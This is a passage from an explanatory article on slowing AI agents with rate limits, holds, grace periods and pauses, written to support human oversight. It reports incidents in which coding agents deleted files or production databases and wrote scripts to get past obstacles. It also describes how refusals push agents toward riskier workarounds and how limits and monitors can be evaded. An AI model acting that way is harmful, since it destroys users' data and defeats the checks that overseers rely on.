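# Deliberately slowing AI agents: enforced delays, rate limits and grace periods

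## What does it mean to slow an AI agent on purpose?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. Companies and individuals now use agents to write and run code, manage files, send messages and make purchases. An agent works much faster than the person responsible for it, so it can finish a harmful action before that person knows it has begun. One remedy is to slow the agent on purpose by adding time that the task does not need. The surrounding software can limit how many actions the agent takes per minute, make an action wait before it takes effect, or keep the effects reversible for a while afterwards. Cloud services and stock exchanges used such delays long before AI agents existed.

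### Agents, tool calls and the harness

A chatbot answers a question and stops, but an agent, as described by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, works in a loop of planning a step, acting, observing the result and adjusting until it finishes the task or needs to check with a person. In Anthropic's example of filing receipts from a business trip, the model transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and vendor, chooses a category and submits the expense through the company's system. If that system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the model reads the message and picks a next step, which may be to ask the user whether it should look up the expense policy. Because these steps aren't written down in advance, nobody can review them all before the agent starts.

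An AI agent's language model only produces text. Some of that text is tool calls. A tool call is a single request to a tool, such as to run a command, send a message or call a web service. Other software, which engineers call the harness, reads the request and carries it out. The harness turns the model's outputs into actions and the outcomes of those actions back into inputs, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government. According to Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, the harness first assembles a prompt, then separates the model's answer into plain text and tool calls, applies its permission rules, executes the action, and adds the result to the record that the model reads next.

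A delay fits between the permission rules and execution, when the harness has received the model's request but nothing has happened yet in the outside world. The harness in *Agentao* (2026) already has most of the functions needed to support a delay: it checks each call, obtains confirmation where the rules require it, and lets a user cancel a call, a whole turn or a background task. After a cancellation, it instructs the model not to retry the action by other means. Without this instruction, the model might treat the cancellation as another obstacle to work around.

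A developer can also write "wait before sending" into the agent's instructions, but this is much weaker than a wait built into the harness. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, examined 1.53 million skills, which are reusable instruction files that people copy from one agent to another. About one in seventeen contained a line that loosens human oversight, for example by telling the agent to publish a release without confirmation. Such a line can undo a wait that exists only as an instruction. If the wait is in the harness, the line cannot remove it but can still steer the agent towards a command option that skips the check.

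The reason to slow agents is that they work faster than people can follow. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that the difficulty grows when several agents and their sub-agents interact. In one incident, an agent deleted data belonging to the company PocketOS in nine seconds. A person watching the screen would have had little chance to read the command, let alone stop it.

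### Four places to add time

Suppose a company asks its agent to email 500 customers about a price change, and the agent puts the wrong price in the message. The company could have added a delay in four places.

One way to slow an agent is to space out its actions with a rate limit, which caps how many actions it may take, or how much value it may move, in a given time. If an agent is sending 500 emails that quote the wrong price, a limit of ten a minute stretches the batch over 50 minutes. A manager who spots the error and stops the agent after six minutes will have let out about 60 emails and held back about 440. The first customers get the wrong price whatever the manager does. The limit's effect also depends on what it counts. If the email tool accepts a list of 500 addresses, the whole batch is a single tool call, and a cap of ten calls a minute would not slow it.

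The cap can change with the agent's behaviour. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Temporal Patterns*, an undated catalogue of designs, proposes a cap that starts at 100 requests a minute and drops to 30, then 10, then zero as signs of trouble accumulate, such as a burst of more than twenty requests in ten seconds. These figures are suggestions and are not based on experiments, but the design is attractive because it would hardly affect an agent in normal use.

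A hold is a fixed wait between the announcement of a single action and its execution, during which someone can cancel it. If the company holds the whole batch for ten minutes, a manager can spare all 500 customers by cancelling within that time but can't spare any of them afterwards. Proposed lengths vary widely. *Time-Delayed Execution*, an entry in the anonymous interface-design catalogue AI Design Patterns, describes an on-screen countdown of five seconds, thirty seconds or several minutes, during which the user can cancel with one click. The Delegation Risk Framework suggests 15 minutes for a notification and 24 hours for deleting data.

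A hold and a rate limit also differ in how the company can discover a mistake. During a hold, the manager has only the draft, so somebody has to find the wrong price by reading it. Under a rate limit, the first few customers may write back to ask about the price, which can reveal the mistake even if nobody in the company has read the email closely. A cautious company could hold the batch first and then release it slowly.

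A third option, the grace period, lets the action happen at once but keeps its effects reversible for a time. It ends at the point of no return, after which nobody can undo the effects. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical assistant whose user wants supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices only when it is too late for a refund. The point of no return is the refund deadline, because the user could have reversed the purchase until then.

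No grace period is available for the 500 emails. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists sending communications among irreversible actions, along with financial transactions and data deletion. The company can send an apology, but customers will still have read the first message. Deletion can be reversible for a time if the company prepares for it. If the task had been to delete 500 customer records, the system could have hidden them immediately and destroyed them a month later, which engineers call a soft delete. *Parallax* (2026) proposes the more general method of taking a snapshot of the affected files or database before every destructive step, but concedes that this cannot guarantee reversal once an action has effects outside the system.

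A large advantage of a grace period, where one is possible, is that the agent does not have to wait. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) bases a rule for automated security work on this. An accountable person defines in advance which actions the machine may take at full speed, and may include only those the organisation can reverse within a time it can tolerate. Any other action needs approval, and if it cannot wait for approval, the machine may not take it.

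Finally, the company could pause the whole system for a time, which may mean stopping one agent with all its tasks or every agent in the organisation. If a monitor detects the unusual volume of outgoing mail after 200 emails and triggers a pause, the other 300 stay unsent, and agents doing unrelated work stop too. Shavit and colleagues suggest that agents "time out" periodically until a human reviews and reauthorises them. They also raise the possibility of automatic shutdowns when risk indicators cross a threshold, and compare these with the circuit breakers that halt stock trading after a steep fall.

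Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that stopping an agent suddenly can leave a task half finished. If an agent arranging a meeting for five people is stopped after sending two invitations, two people will expect a meeting that nobody is organising. They propose that the agent prepare a fallback before it starts, such as a script that tells the two invitees what has happened. In the email case, the company would need at least a list of the 200 customers who have already received the wrong price.

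### What silence means

Many agents already use permission prompts, which block the agent until a person answers a request for approval. A prompt can look like a hold, with a description of the action and a button to refuse it. But if nobody responds, the 500 emails go out when a hold ends, whereas under a prompt they never go out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a form of prompt suited to long tasks, in which the agent pauses, notifies a person by email or chat, and resumes when it has approval.

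The distinction is much older than language models. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) reproduces a list of ten levels of supervisory control, based on the work of the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level 5 the machine executes its suggestion if the supervisor approves. At level 6 it allows the supervisor "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution", which is effectively a hold. At level 7 it acts first and then informs the supervisor, which is useful only if there is a grace period.

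Delays take less of the user's attention than approval prompts because the user has to act only when something is wrong. If an agent makes 200 tool calls and one of them is harmful, a user with prompts must answer all 200, saying yes to 199, while a user with delays only has to click once to cancel the harmful call. If the user goes to lunch, an agent that needs approval sits idle at its first call, while a delayed agent loses only the waiting time. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends that the controlling software trace which planned actions depend on the delayed one and let the rest continue, which can reduce the time lost.

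Saving users' attention may matter more than saving their time. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic likewise acknowledges that users sometimes ignore the content of repeated prompts when a task takes dozens of actions. Prompts that people answer without reading provide little protection and still interrupt them.

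The lunch break also shows why delays are weaker than prompts. With a prompt, the harmful call waits until the user returns, but with a hold it goes ahead, because the system treats a person who is absent, distracted or still undecided as having agreed. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* rejects the veto arrangement for weapons on these grounds, arguing that a short time to veto leaves no room for doubt and reinforces automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes. Weapons are the extreme case, and the objection is somewhat weaker for a newsletter with a day-long window, but it applies fully to a bank transfer with a five-second countdown.

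It is also hard to know when to step in. Dekker and Woods gave air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers simulated incidents from a future system in which controllers would intervene only in exceptional cases. Early intervention was difficult to justify, and late intervention meant taking over a situation that was already deteriorating. A hold removes the second problem because the situation does not get worse while the emails wait, so cancelling in the ninth minute works as well as cancelling in the first. A rate limit leaves both problems in place, since more emails go out with every minute spent gathering evidence.

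Requiring human approval does not guarantee that mistakes are caught either. The US Army's Patriot air defence system has an automatic mode, in which it fires unless a human halts it, and a semi-automatic mode, in which a human must order the engagement. In 2003 it was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed three people in all. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* notes that in some of these incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a human confirmed an engagement against a wrongly identified target. An approval prompt therefore does little when the overseer trusts the machine too much, although it does protect against the overseer being absent.

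Some designs called delays are really prompts. The 24-hour "cooling off period" in Delegation Risk Framework ends with a final confirmation, so the action still doesn't happen if nobody responds, and the wait only prevents hasty approval. A pause that ends by itself after ten minutes is a delay, but the time-out that Shavit and colleagues propose is a prompt, because it lasts until a person reauthorises the agent.

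### What has to happen before the time runs out

Added time helps only if someone or something notices the action, judges that it is wrong and can stop it before the time runs out. The response time is the time from the start of a harmful action, or from its announcement, to the moment a person has stopped it. A hold works only if it lasts longer than that. If the manager sees the notification after three minutes, needs two more to find the wrong price and another to cancel the batch, the response time is six minutes, so a ten-minute hold is long enough but a five-minute hold is too short. A grace period runs from the action to the point of no return, and the manager has to undo the damage within it. A rate limit has no such deadline, but at ten emails a minute, about 60 emails go out during the same six minutes.

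A reviewer also needs more than time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists usable evidence, the authority to intervene, and a means of changing the outcome. A notice that reads "about to email 500 customers" is not usable evidence if the error is in the text of the message, because the manager can't see it. Similarly, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single tool call. Authority is missing when the employee who sees the countdown is too junior to stop the mailing. And a cancel button has to act on the harness, because a message asking the model to stop may arrive after the harness has sent the batch.

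A program can watch for problems during a delay instead of a person. Partnership on AI recommends automated monitors that follow an agent's actions in real time, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or call in a human. A program could check every outgoing price against the price list during a hold of a few seconds, which would be far too short for a manager. Shavit and colleagues point out, however, that hidden malicious instructions that hijack an agent may also hijack a monitoring model that reads the same text.

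A company can test whether a particular delay meets these conditions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that evaluations of oversight should measure detection, the quality of the intervention, time, mental load and recovery, rather than only check that an approval button exists. For the mailing agent, a simple trial would be to put a wrong price into a test batch, start the ten-minute hold, and see whether anybody cancels the batch.

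## How does a rate limit work, and how much harm does it cap?

A cap of ten emails a minute could mean one email every six seconds, which is stricter than most work needs. An agent may read eight files at once and then spend a minute on the next step, so its calls come in bunches even though its average rate is low. Engineers therefore often use a token bucket, a counter that allows short bursts but holds the long-run average to a fixed rate.

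### The token bucket

The token bucket holds at most *b* tokens and refills at *r* tokens a minute. Each action uses one token. Actions go ahead immediately while tokens remain, but when the bucket is empty, the software either delays the next action until a token arrives or refuses it. Tokens stop accumulating once the bucket is full, so an agent that has been idle all weekend still starts on Monday with *b* tokens. (These are unrelated to the text tokens that language models process.) The method comes from computer networks, where *General Characterization Parameters for Integrated Service Network Elements* (Shenker and Wroclawski, 1997) defined it by the same two numbers.

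Suppose *b* is 20 and *r* is 10 a minute. An agent can make 20 calls in its first second. After that, it has to wait about six seconds for each call. If the agent then pauses for two minutes, the bucket fills up and the agent can make another burst of 20 calls.

*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of an online networking textbook, distinguishes delaying excess traffic from dropping it. Dropping is simpler because delayed traffic has to be stored somewhere. If an AI agent's call is delayed, it goes through a little later without any new decision by the model, but a refused call returns an error, and the model then has to decide what to try next.

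A token bucket is useful mainly because it puts a firm upper limit on the number of actions an agent can take. Over *T* minutes, the agent can spend the tokens in the bucket at the start (at most *b*) and those that arrive in the meantime (at most *rT*), so it can take at most *b* + *rT* actions. If no single action can do more than *h* of harm, the total harm is at most (*b* + *rT*) × *h*.

When a person is trying to stop an agent, *T* is the person's response time. A faster response reduces *rT* but not *b*, because the agent can use the whole burst in the first second. A company should therefore set the burst small enough that it could tolerate the harm if the agent used all of it.

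The formula can also be used to set the rate: if a company can tolerate *L* harmful actions, *r* can be at most (*L* − *b*) / *T*. With a tolerable loss of 30 actions, a burst of 10 and a response time of five minutes, the agent may take four actions a minute. If the only person who could stop it is away for an hour, the limit falls to one action every three minutes. If that person is away for eight hours overnight, the limit is one action every 24 minutes, which is too slow for most work.

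### The 48,218 deleted files

In September 2026 a developer said on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. That is about 468 files a second. A rate limit with a bucket of 20 deletions, refilled at 10 a minute, would have capped the loss at 20 + 50 = 70 files if the developer took five minutes to stop the agent. The agent would have needed more than three days to delete all 48,218.

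Whether a limit would have achieved this depends on how the agent deleted the files. The fullest account is a Russian news report, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026). The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a separate copy of the project. The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote a replacement that would delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The new script followed them into the live project and erased what it found there. It logged 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old copy. The script had finished by the time the agent told the developer that it had broken something.

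Nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The news reports are all based on the developer's own post, though they give the same cause. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives the same figures and adds that the agent had completed the first ten of its eleven tasks without trouble.

According to this account, one script did all the deleting, and starting a script takes a single tool call. A limit of ten tool calls a minute, or even one an hour, would have let it through. Keeping the loss to 70 files would have required software that counted deletions at the file system, where the computer carries them out one by one.

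But a simple count at the file system would also have slowed the 7,332 deletions that the developer wanted, which would have taken about 12 hours at the same rate. A better rule would leave deletions inside the old copy unlimited and apply the small bucket everywhere else. The software would have to follow each link to the file's real location before counting, because a file reached through a junction appears to be inside the copy.

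Losing even 70 files might be serious, because files differ in value. The script also reached the folder holding the project's version history, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that this history was beyond recovery. The formula's harm per action therefore has to be that of the worst action the limit allows, which may be far above the average.

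The same problem arises with much shorter commands. Willison (2025) recorded a case in which Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac with one command, because the list of folders to remove mistakenly included the user's home directory. A rate limit that counted deletions at the file system would have slowed this command too. It would not have helped PocketOS. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* describes how that company lost its production database and backups after a single request to its hosting provider. When one request can destroy everything, any rate limit that lets requests through is too high, so the protection has to come from a hold or a grace period.

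### Counting consequences

Most limits count calls. A limit can track harm more closely if some actions use more tokens than others. Network engineers already do this when they deduct one token per byte, so that a large packet uses more of the allowance than a small one. An agent that issues refunds could use one token per dollar. If its bucket held 500 tokens and refilled at 100 a minute, the agent could pay out at most $1,000 in five minutes, however it divided the money. It could also never issue a single refund above $500, because the bucket never holds more than 500 tokens.

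Weights can also fix the email example. If a message to 500 customers uses 500 tokens, the agent gains nothing by sending them all in one call. This works because the harness can count the recipients in the request before acting on it, but it can't count the files a script will delete, since that depends on what the script finds on the disk.

A company can also set separate limits for different types of action. An agent usually reads far more than it writes, and reading a file does not damage it, so the company can allow hundreds of reads a minute but only a few writes. An agent can still leak what it has read, but a limit on outgoing messages addresses that risk more directly than a limit on reads.

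A company can also apply two rate limits over different periods. The textbook chapter describes pairs of buckets in which one controls the peak rate and the other the long-term average. The long-term limit matters for agents because a bucket of 20 that refills at 10 a minute allows only 70 actions in five minutes but 14,420 in a day. If the agent normally needs fewer than 200 actions a day, a daily cap of 200 doesn't interfere with its normal work and cuts the maximum number of actions in a day by a factor of about 70. A daily spending cap works the same way for an agent that makes purchases.

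Whether a limit holds also depends on when it counts an action. In August 2026 Amazon's cloud division, AWS, released Dogwood, a language for writing rules that take an agent's earlier actions into account. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an easy mistake in such rules. Suppose an agent may transfer at most $5,000 in total, and it requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when the requests arrive, so all three go through and the agent sends $6,000. If the rule adds up requests instead, it blocks the third transfer. This problem arises in practice because agents often make several calls in parallel.

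### Limits at GitHub and Amazon

GitHub, which hosts software projects, offers Agentic Workflows, a system for running AI agents on those projects. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* explains that the agent can only read. To change something, it submits a request, which a separate job with write permission carries out. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists a default maximum for each type of change, such as one new issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks), one updated issue and one closed issue.

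These maximums work like a bucket that never refills, so the bound is *b* whether someone responds in five minutes or the next morning. But each new run gets a new allowance, so the number of runs needs a limit too. GitHub lets a project cap how often each user may start a workflow, for example at five runs an hour. By default this cap exempts everyone with permission to write to the project, so it mainly restrains outsiders.

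GitHub applies the same default maximum of one when a workflow assigns work to another agent. Its example is a workflow that starts three agents, each of which starts three more. At that rate, the fifth round alone would start 243 agents. With a maximum of one, each round starts one agent.

GitHub also builds in two delays that users cannot switch off. The system waits ten seconds between agent assignments and five seconds between the workflows it starts. If a project raises the maximum and assigns work to five agents, the waits add up to about 40 seconds. Someone already watching could cancel in that time, but 40 seconds is short for someone who first has to notice an alert.

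Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the AWS platform for building and running agents, applies rate limits at a gateway that carries an agent's calls to tools and models. According to AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway*, a company can set limits by caller, by tool or by the service that receives the call, and each call has to satisfy every limit that applies to it. A limit of zero blocks a caller completely, so it could serve as an emergency stop, but the change can take up to 30 seconds to reach the gateway.

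The units are less helpful because they don't measure what a request does. According to AWS's *Rate limit metrics*, the gateway can limit requests, open connections and the amount of text that models process. If the limiting service is unavailable, the gateway lets requests through, and AWS warns customers not to rely on rate limits alone for security. Letting requests through is sensible for a business that would rather overspend than interrupt its service, but it means that the cap on harm holds only while the limiter is working.

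Rules written in Dogwood come closer to measuring consequences. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* shows a rule that refuses a transfer once the total requested over five minutes reaches 3,000, so two transfers of 1,000 succeed and a third fails. Another rule caps the total at 60,000 over 24 hours, and a cool-down rule refuses any transfer within a minute of the last completed one. Because the cool-down starts only when a transfer completes, it is probably open to the mistake InfoQ describes, where several transfers requested together could all pass before the first one completes.

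These rules require the system to keep a reliable record of past actions, and checks can slow down as that record grows. Companies also can't use the automated analysis that AWS offers for its simpler rules, which consider each request on its own.

### Limits that save money and limits that buy time

AWS presents its gateway limits mainly as a way to control costs. In AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, the typical problem is an agent that keeps retrying a broken tool all night and uses up its budget for model calls. Such a limit works even if nobody is awake, and a company using one can calculate it from the budget.

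A rate limit meant to give people time to react has to be calculated from their response time and the loss they can tolerate. The result can be very different from a limit set to control cost. One AWS example allows each caller 300 requests a minute, which may be a reasonable ceiling on cost. But if each request deletes a customer record, an agent could delete 1,500 records in the five minutes a person might need to react.

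Many existing limits were not designed for either purpose. In the blog post *The Rate Limit You Set for Humans*, the engineer Pan argues that online services often chose a figure such as 100 requests a minute because no customer came near it. An agent that makes a request every 30 milliseconds uses up this allowance in three seconds. If the service then makes the agent wait for the rest of the minute, it protects its computers, but the first 100 requests have already gone through almost as fast as they would have without a limit. Reducing the number of requests an agent can make in quick succession would help somebody trying to intervene more than lowering the average rate.

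A limit meant to give people time to respond also needs an alarm. If an agent reaches its cap at midnight and nobody finds out until morning, the limit has only spread the damage over the night. AgentCore includes the name of the limit in each refusal and in its usage statistics, so a company could set up an alert for whenever an agent reaches it. Pan suggests also watching for other signs of trouble, such as repeated retries after errors, and cutting the agent off when they appear.

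### How limits fail

A rate limit alone doesn't stop a retry loop. At ten calls a minute, an agent stuck in a loop for eight hours still makes about 4,800 calls. A cap of five or ten attempts would stop it. GitHub uses a time limit instead and ends the agent's part of a workflow after 20 minutes by default.

Refusals can also push an agent towards a more dangerous method. An agent limited to deleting ten files a minute through its file tool could write a script that deletes them all in one call. In the September incident, the agent wrote its script after finding that the existing one could not do the job, and a refused call is a similar obstacle. This is a reason to delay excess calls instead of refusing them, and to count operations at a level below scripts, so that each deletion a script makes is counted.

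Splitting the work among agents defeats a limit more directly. If each agent has its own bucket, *N* agents together can take *N* × (*b* + *rT*) actions. With 20 sub-agents, the maximum loss rises from 70 files to 1,400. This can happen without any agent intending it, since dividing a large task among sub-agents is a normal way to finish it sooner. Giving each user a single bucket, shared by all their agents, prevents the increase, but a background agent can then use up the allowance its user needs. Pan therefore recommends separate buckets for people, scheduled jobs and agents within each customer account.

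That arrangement is fair to users, but a harm limit is best placed on the thing that needs protection. If a customer database has one bucket for all deletions, the same cap applies however many agents or accounts send the requests. AgentCore allows something like this by letting a company set a limit for a whole tool as well as for individual callers.

AgentCore's limits on sequences of actions are easier to escape. Each limit applies within a single session, and the caller supplies the session ID. AWS warns that a caller can reset the count by starting a new session, and that spending totals do not carry over. The limits can restrain an agent that makes a mistake within a session, but they are weak against an attacker who has taken control of the agent.

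Finally, harm can add up without ever reaching the cap. AWS gives the example of an agent that places many orders, each too small to need approval, while nobody tracks the total. Capping the running total solves that case, but slower errors can stay under that cap too. If an agent may refund $1,000 a day and wrongly refunds $200 a day, it never reaches the limit, and after 30 days the company has lost $6,000. Lowering the cap would not help much, because it would block correct refunds too. The company would do better to have somebody check a few refunds each day, which would shorten the response time from a month to perhaps a day or two.

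## How do countdowns and undo-send windows work?

After a user clicks Send, Gmail holds the message for a few seconds and shows an "Undo" button before sending it. Users can choose a window of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. The feature began as an experiment in 2009 and became an official part of Gmail's web version in 2015 (Kokalitcheva, 2015, *Gmail now officially lets you 'Undo Send' those really embarrassing e-mails*). Ask Leo!'s *How Does "Undo Send" Work?* suggests "delay send" as a more accurate name, because Gmail can only cancel a message it hasn't sent yet.

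### Undo-send and true recall

Some business email systems also offer true recall, which tries to delete a message after delivery. When a sender requests a recall in Microsoft's Exchange Online, software looks for the original message in each recipient's mailbox and deletes it. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* explains that the system keeps trying for up to 24 hours and by default also removes messages that recipients have already read. Microsoft told a customer that recall works on any message in the Sent folder, however old.

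But recall depends on the recipient's system. It can't remove a copy that a recipient has forwarded by hand, and until August 2026 it worked only within a single organisation. Microsoft then extended it to other organisations that use Exchange Online, but only if the recipient's organisation switches the feature on and lists the sender's organisation as trusted (Microsoft, *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online*, 2026). Messages to Gmail or Proton addresses still can't be recalled (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging*, 2026).

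Recall would therefore do little for the company that emailed 500 customers the wrong price. Its customers use different email providers, and deleting a message doesn't help once somebody has acted on it. A hold doesn't depend on the recipients' systems because the message hasn't left the sender's system.

### What Facebook users did with ten seconds

How people use a few seconds of delay is harder to establish. The most direct evidence comes from two small trials on Facebook. *Privacy Nudges for Social Media*, by Wang, Leon and colleagues, describes the first, in which 21 users were given a browser add-on that changed how Facebook handled their posts. It ran in the summer of 2012. Seven users got a ten-second countdown after clicking "Post", during which they could cancel the post, edit it, or skip the wait with a "Post now" button. Another eight got the same countdown with an automatic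 comment on the post's tone, and the other six saw pictures of people who would be able to read the post. Everyone used Facebook normally for about 11 days and then with the changes for about 12.

Some users used the time to fix typos, tone down angry posts and cancel trivial ones. One man typed a comment with a mild curse in it, then cut it to "Wow." The countdown held another man up even when he knew exactly what he wanted to say, and he found it "at times annoying and at times handy". Some participants in the trial said they began to ignore the changes after several days.

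In *From Facebook Regrets to Facebook Privacy Nudges*, a longer article on the trial, Wang and colleagues report no statistically significant effect on posting. Posts did fall in both countdown groups, from 249 to 108 among the seven users with the plain countdown and from 215 to 141 among the eight whose countdown came with a comment on tone. They rose from 215 to 281 among the six users who saw only pictures. However, software faults temporarily stopped posts from appearing in both countdown groups, and one man accounts for 97 of the plain-countdown group's 141-post drop.

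The team's second trial, published in 2014, had 28 users and lasted six weeks. It combined the pictures with a ten-second countdown, down from 20 seconds in an early version. Kafalı (2017) summarises the results in *Usable Privacy*, a set of university lecture slides. Users clicked "Post now" on 64% of status updates and 25% of comments. Five people edited a status update during the countdown and 18 edited a comment, but users cancelled less than 1% of all posts. Fourteen users liked the changes, ten disliked them and four were indifferent. Users preferred the pictures to the countdown.

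Even a perfect countdown would lead to few cancellations, since only 66 of 321 people in a 2011 survey by Wang and colleagues said they had ever regretted a post on a social network. A cancellation rate below 1% therefore doesn't mean that the countdown failed. But neither trial could measure how many regrets the countdown prevented. The trials show that some people use ten seconds to improve their wording, which is weaker evidence than a count of serious mistakes avoided.

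Later studies often combine a pause with a question. The 2022 review *How can we combat online misinformation?* describes an experiment in which Fazio asked people to pause for a few seconds and consider whether a post was accurate before sharing it. The pause appeared to help, although the review notes that other researchers have contested results of this kind. Twitter tested a prompt with no timer. When users were about to post something offensive, the site showed them the text again and asked whether they wanted to review it. *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021) reports that this reduced offensive posts, so a second look may help even without an enforced wait.

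*Not Too Long, Not Too Short* (2024) reports an experiment that varied how long 100 people had to reflect before commenting on an issue. There was an optimal time for writing a short comment, and extra time mainly helped people who would otherwise have taken less than that. However, the participants were writing their own opinions, which is a different task from checking an agent's work.

### The steps of a hold on an agent's action

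Holding an agent's action takes more steps than holding an email. Suppose the company puts a ten-minute hold on the message to 500 customers. The agent makes a tool call to send it, and the harness queues the call with the recipients and text fixed. If the agent could still edit the message, the manager might review one version and the harness send another. Any change should therefore cancel the queued call and start a new wait.

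The harness then notifies the manager and starts the countdown. It also has to tell the model that the call is pending. Gmail displays "Message sent" while a message is still waiting, which does little harm to a person who knows about the Undo button. An agent operating Gmail through a browser might believe this and tell the sales team that customers now know the new price. If the manager then cancelled the email, the sales team would wrongly think that customers had been told.

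When the ten minutes are up, the harness rechecks that the action still makes sense and carries it out. If the manager has cancelled, the harness removes the call from the queue and, like Agentao, tells the model not to retry by other means.

The Delegation Risk Framework suggests waits of an hour for publishing content and four hours for large transactions. Someone with higher authority could shorten a wait as long as at least five minutes remain, and anyone who marks more than half of their requests as urgent would be flagged. If several small actions from the same source would together have a large effect, they all get a longer wait. Without that rule, an agent could split the 500 emails into 50 batches of ten, each small enough for a short wait or none.

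### What the notice has to tell the manager

The notice in the example has to describe the email and state that the agent is sending it, because the manager didn't write the email and may not have known it was about to be sent. Gmail can leave this out because its user has just written the message and clicked send.

In *Designing For Agentic AI*, Yocco recommends plain language, such as "Cancel flight AA123 to San Francisco" instead of "Executing API call to cancel_booking(id: 4A7B)". If an action has several steps, the notice should list them in order. Yocco also suggests testing a notice by showing it to people, hiding it, and asking them ten seconds later what the agent was going to do. This test would work well for a hold.

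A good notice for the price email would show the email's full text, with the new price next to the one in the company's price list. It would also give the time the email will go out unless the manager cancels, because people used to permission prompts may otherwise assume that nothing will happen until they answer.

The notice should also show who will be affected. In the first Facebook trial, one woman cancelled a snide remark because she saw a colleague's picture among the people who could read it. If the notice showed the number of recipients and a few of their names, the manager could notice that the agent had chosen the whole customer list instead of a test group.

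Yocco would not let this email go out without explicit approval, which he considers essential for anything irreversible, any payment, and any action that shares information with other people. Requiring approval is safer when the manager is away, but his rule covers most of the actions a company might want to hold. He also wants users to accept more than 85% of plans unchanged, which risks approval fatigue, so it makes sense to save prompts for the worst cases and use holds for more routine ones.

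### When the world changes during the wait

The manager judges the action when the notice arrives, but the harness carries it out later. Little may change in ten minutes, but over 24 hours the company might revise its price again, some customers might unsubscribe, or a colleague might save work in a folder that was empty when the agent asked to delete it. The manager's decision not to cancel would then be based on outdated information.

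The harness can catch changes that happen during the wait by recording the important facts when the agent announces the action and checking them again just before execution. For a deletion, these might be the number of files in the folder and the date of the latest change. If any of the facts have changed, the harness should return the action to the agent without executing it, and any new version should start a new wait.

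The recheck has to look at the real files or records, because the model may be wrong about them. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes how a user asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and moved each file to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed the files one by one. A hold alone might not have saved them, since "move files to the new folder" sounds harmless. Checking that the folder existed would have stopped the first move.

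A delay can also make a good plan fail. In one of Yocco's examples, an airline cancels a flight, and a travel agent program plans to cancel the old booking, claim a refund and book a seat on a 2:30 p.m. flight. During an hour's hold, another traveller might take the last seat. If the harness held only the new booking and let the cancellation through, the user could end up with no booking. The harness should hold all the steps together and confirm that the seat is still available before starting the first.

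### Why a few seconds rarely suit an unattended agent

Undo-send works well for slips that people notice almost immediately, such as a missing attachment or a wrong name in the address line, because the sender is looking at the screen and knows what the message was supposed to be. But a few seconds aren't always enough to notice a slip. One woman in the research on Facebook regrets meant to share a video of her daughter's first steps, accidentally uploaded a private video with it, and found out the next day from the comments. A countdown alone would probably not have helped her, but one that displayed both videos might have.

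When an agent makes a mistake, its user has no immediate sense that something is wrong and may not see the notice before a 30-second countdown ends. If the agent is working overnight, the countdown would only delay the mistake. At PocketOS, a ten-second countdown would have helped only if somebody had been watching and had understood the request at once.

AI Design Patterns and the Delegation Risk Framework propose waits for agents, but these are not features of a product. Yocco's six design patterns include approval before an action and, after it, an undo button with a stated deadline, such as 15 minutes, but no countdown between the two. GitHub's built-in waits are part of a working product but last only seconds.

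A delay built into software may also not apply to an agent that uses it. Gmail's Undo button is part of an interface made for people, and an agent that sends mail through a direct connection to the service may bypass it. The company can check by having the agent send a test message and trying to cancel it. If the message arrives immediately, the harness has to hold messages before sending them.

Short countdowns are still useful when someone is working alongside an agent. A programmer who sees that the agent will delete the wrong folder in ten seconds can stop it with one click, and the wait barely slows the work. A harness could use a short countdown while the user is active and a hold of minutes or hours when the user has been away for a while. For actions the system can reverse, such as deleting stored files, a grace period of several days may be better than any countdown.

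## What do deletion and recovery windows in cloud services show?

Cloud customers sometimes delete the wrong thing, so many services use soft delete, which disables an item immediately but destroys it only after a grace period. The designs differ in ways that matter for AI agents, such as whether anyone can skip the wait and whether people learn of the deletion in time to undo it.

### Encryption keys that stop working at once

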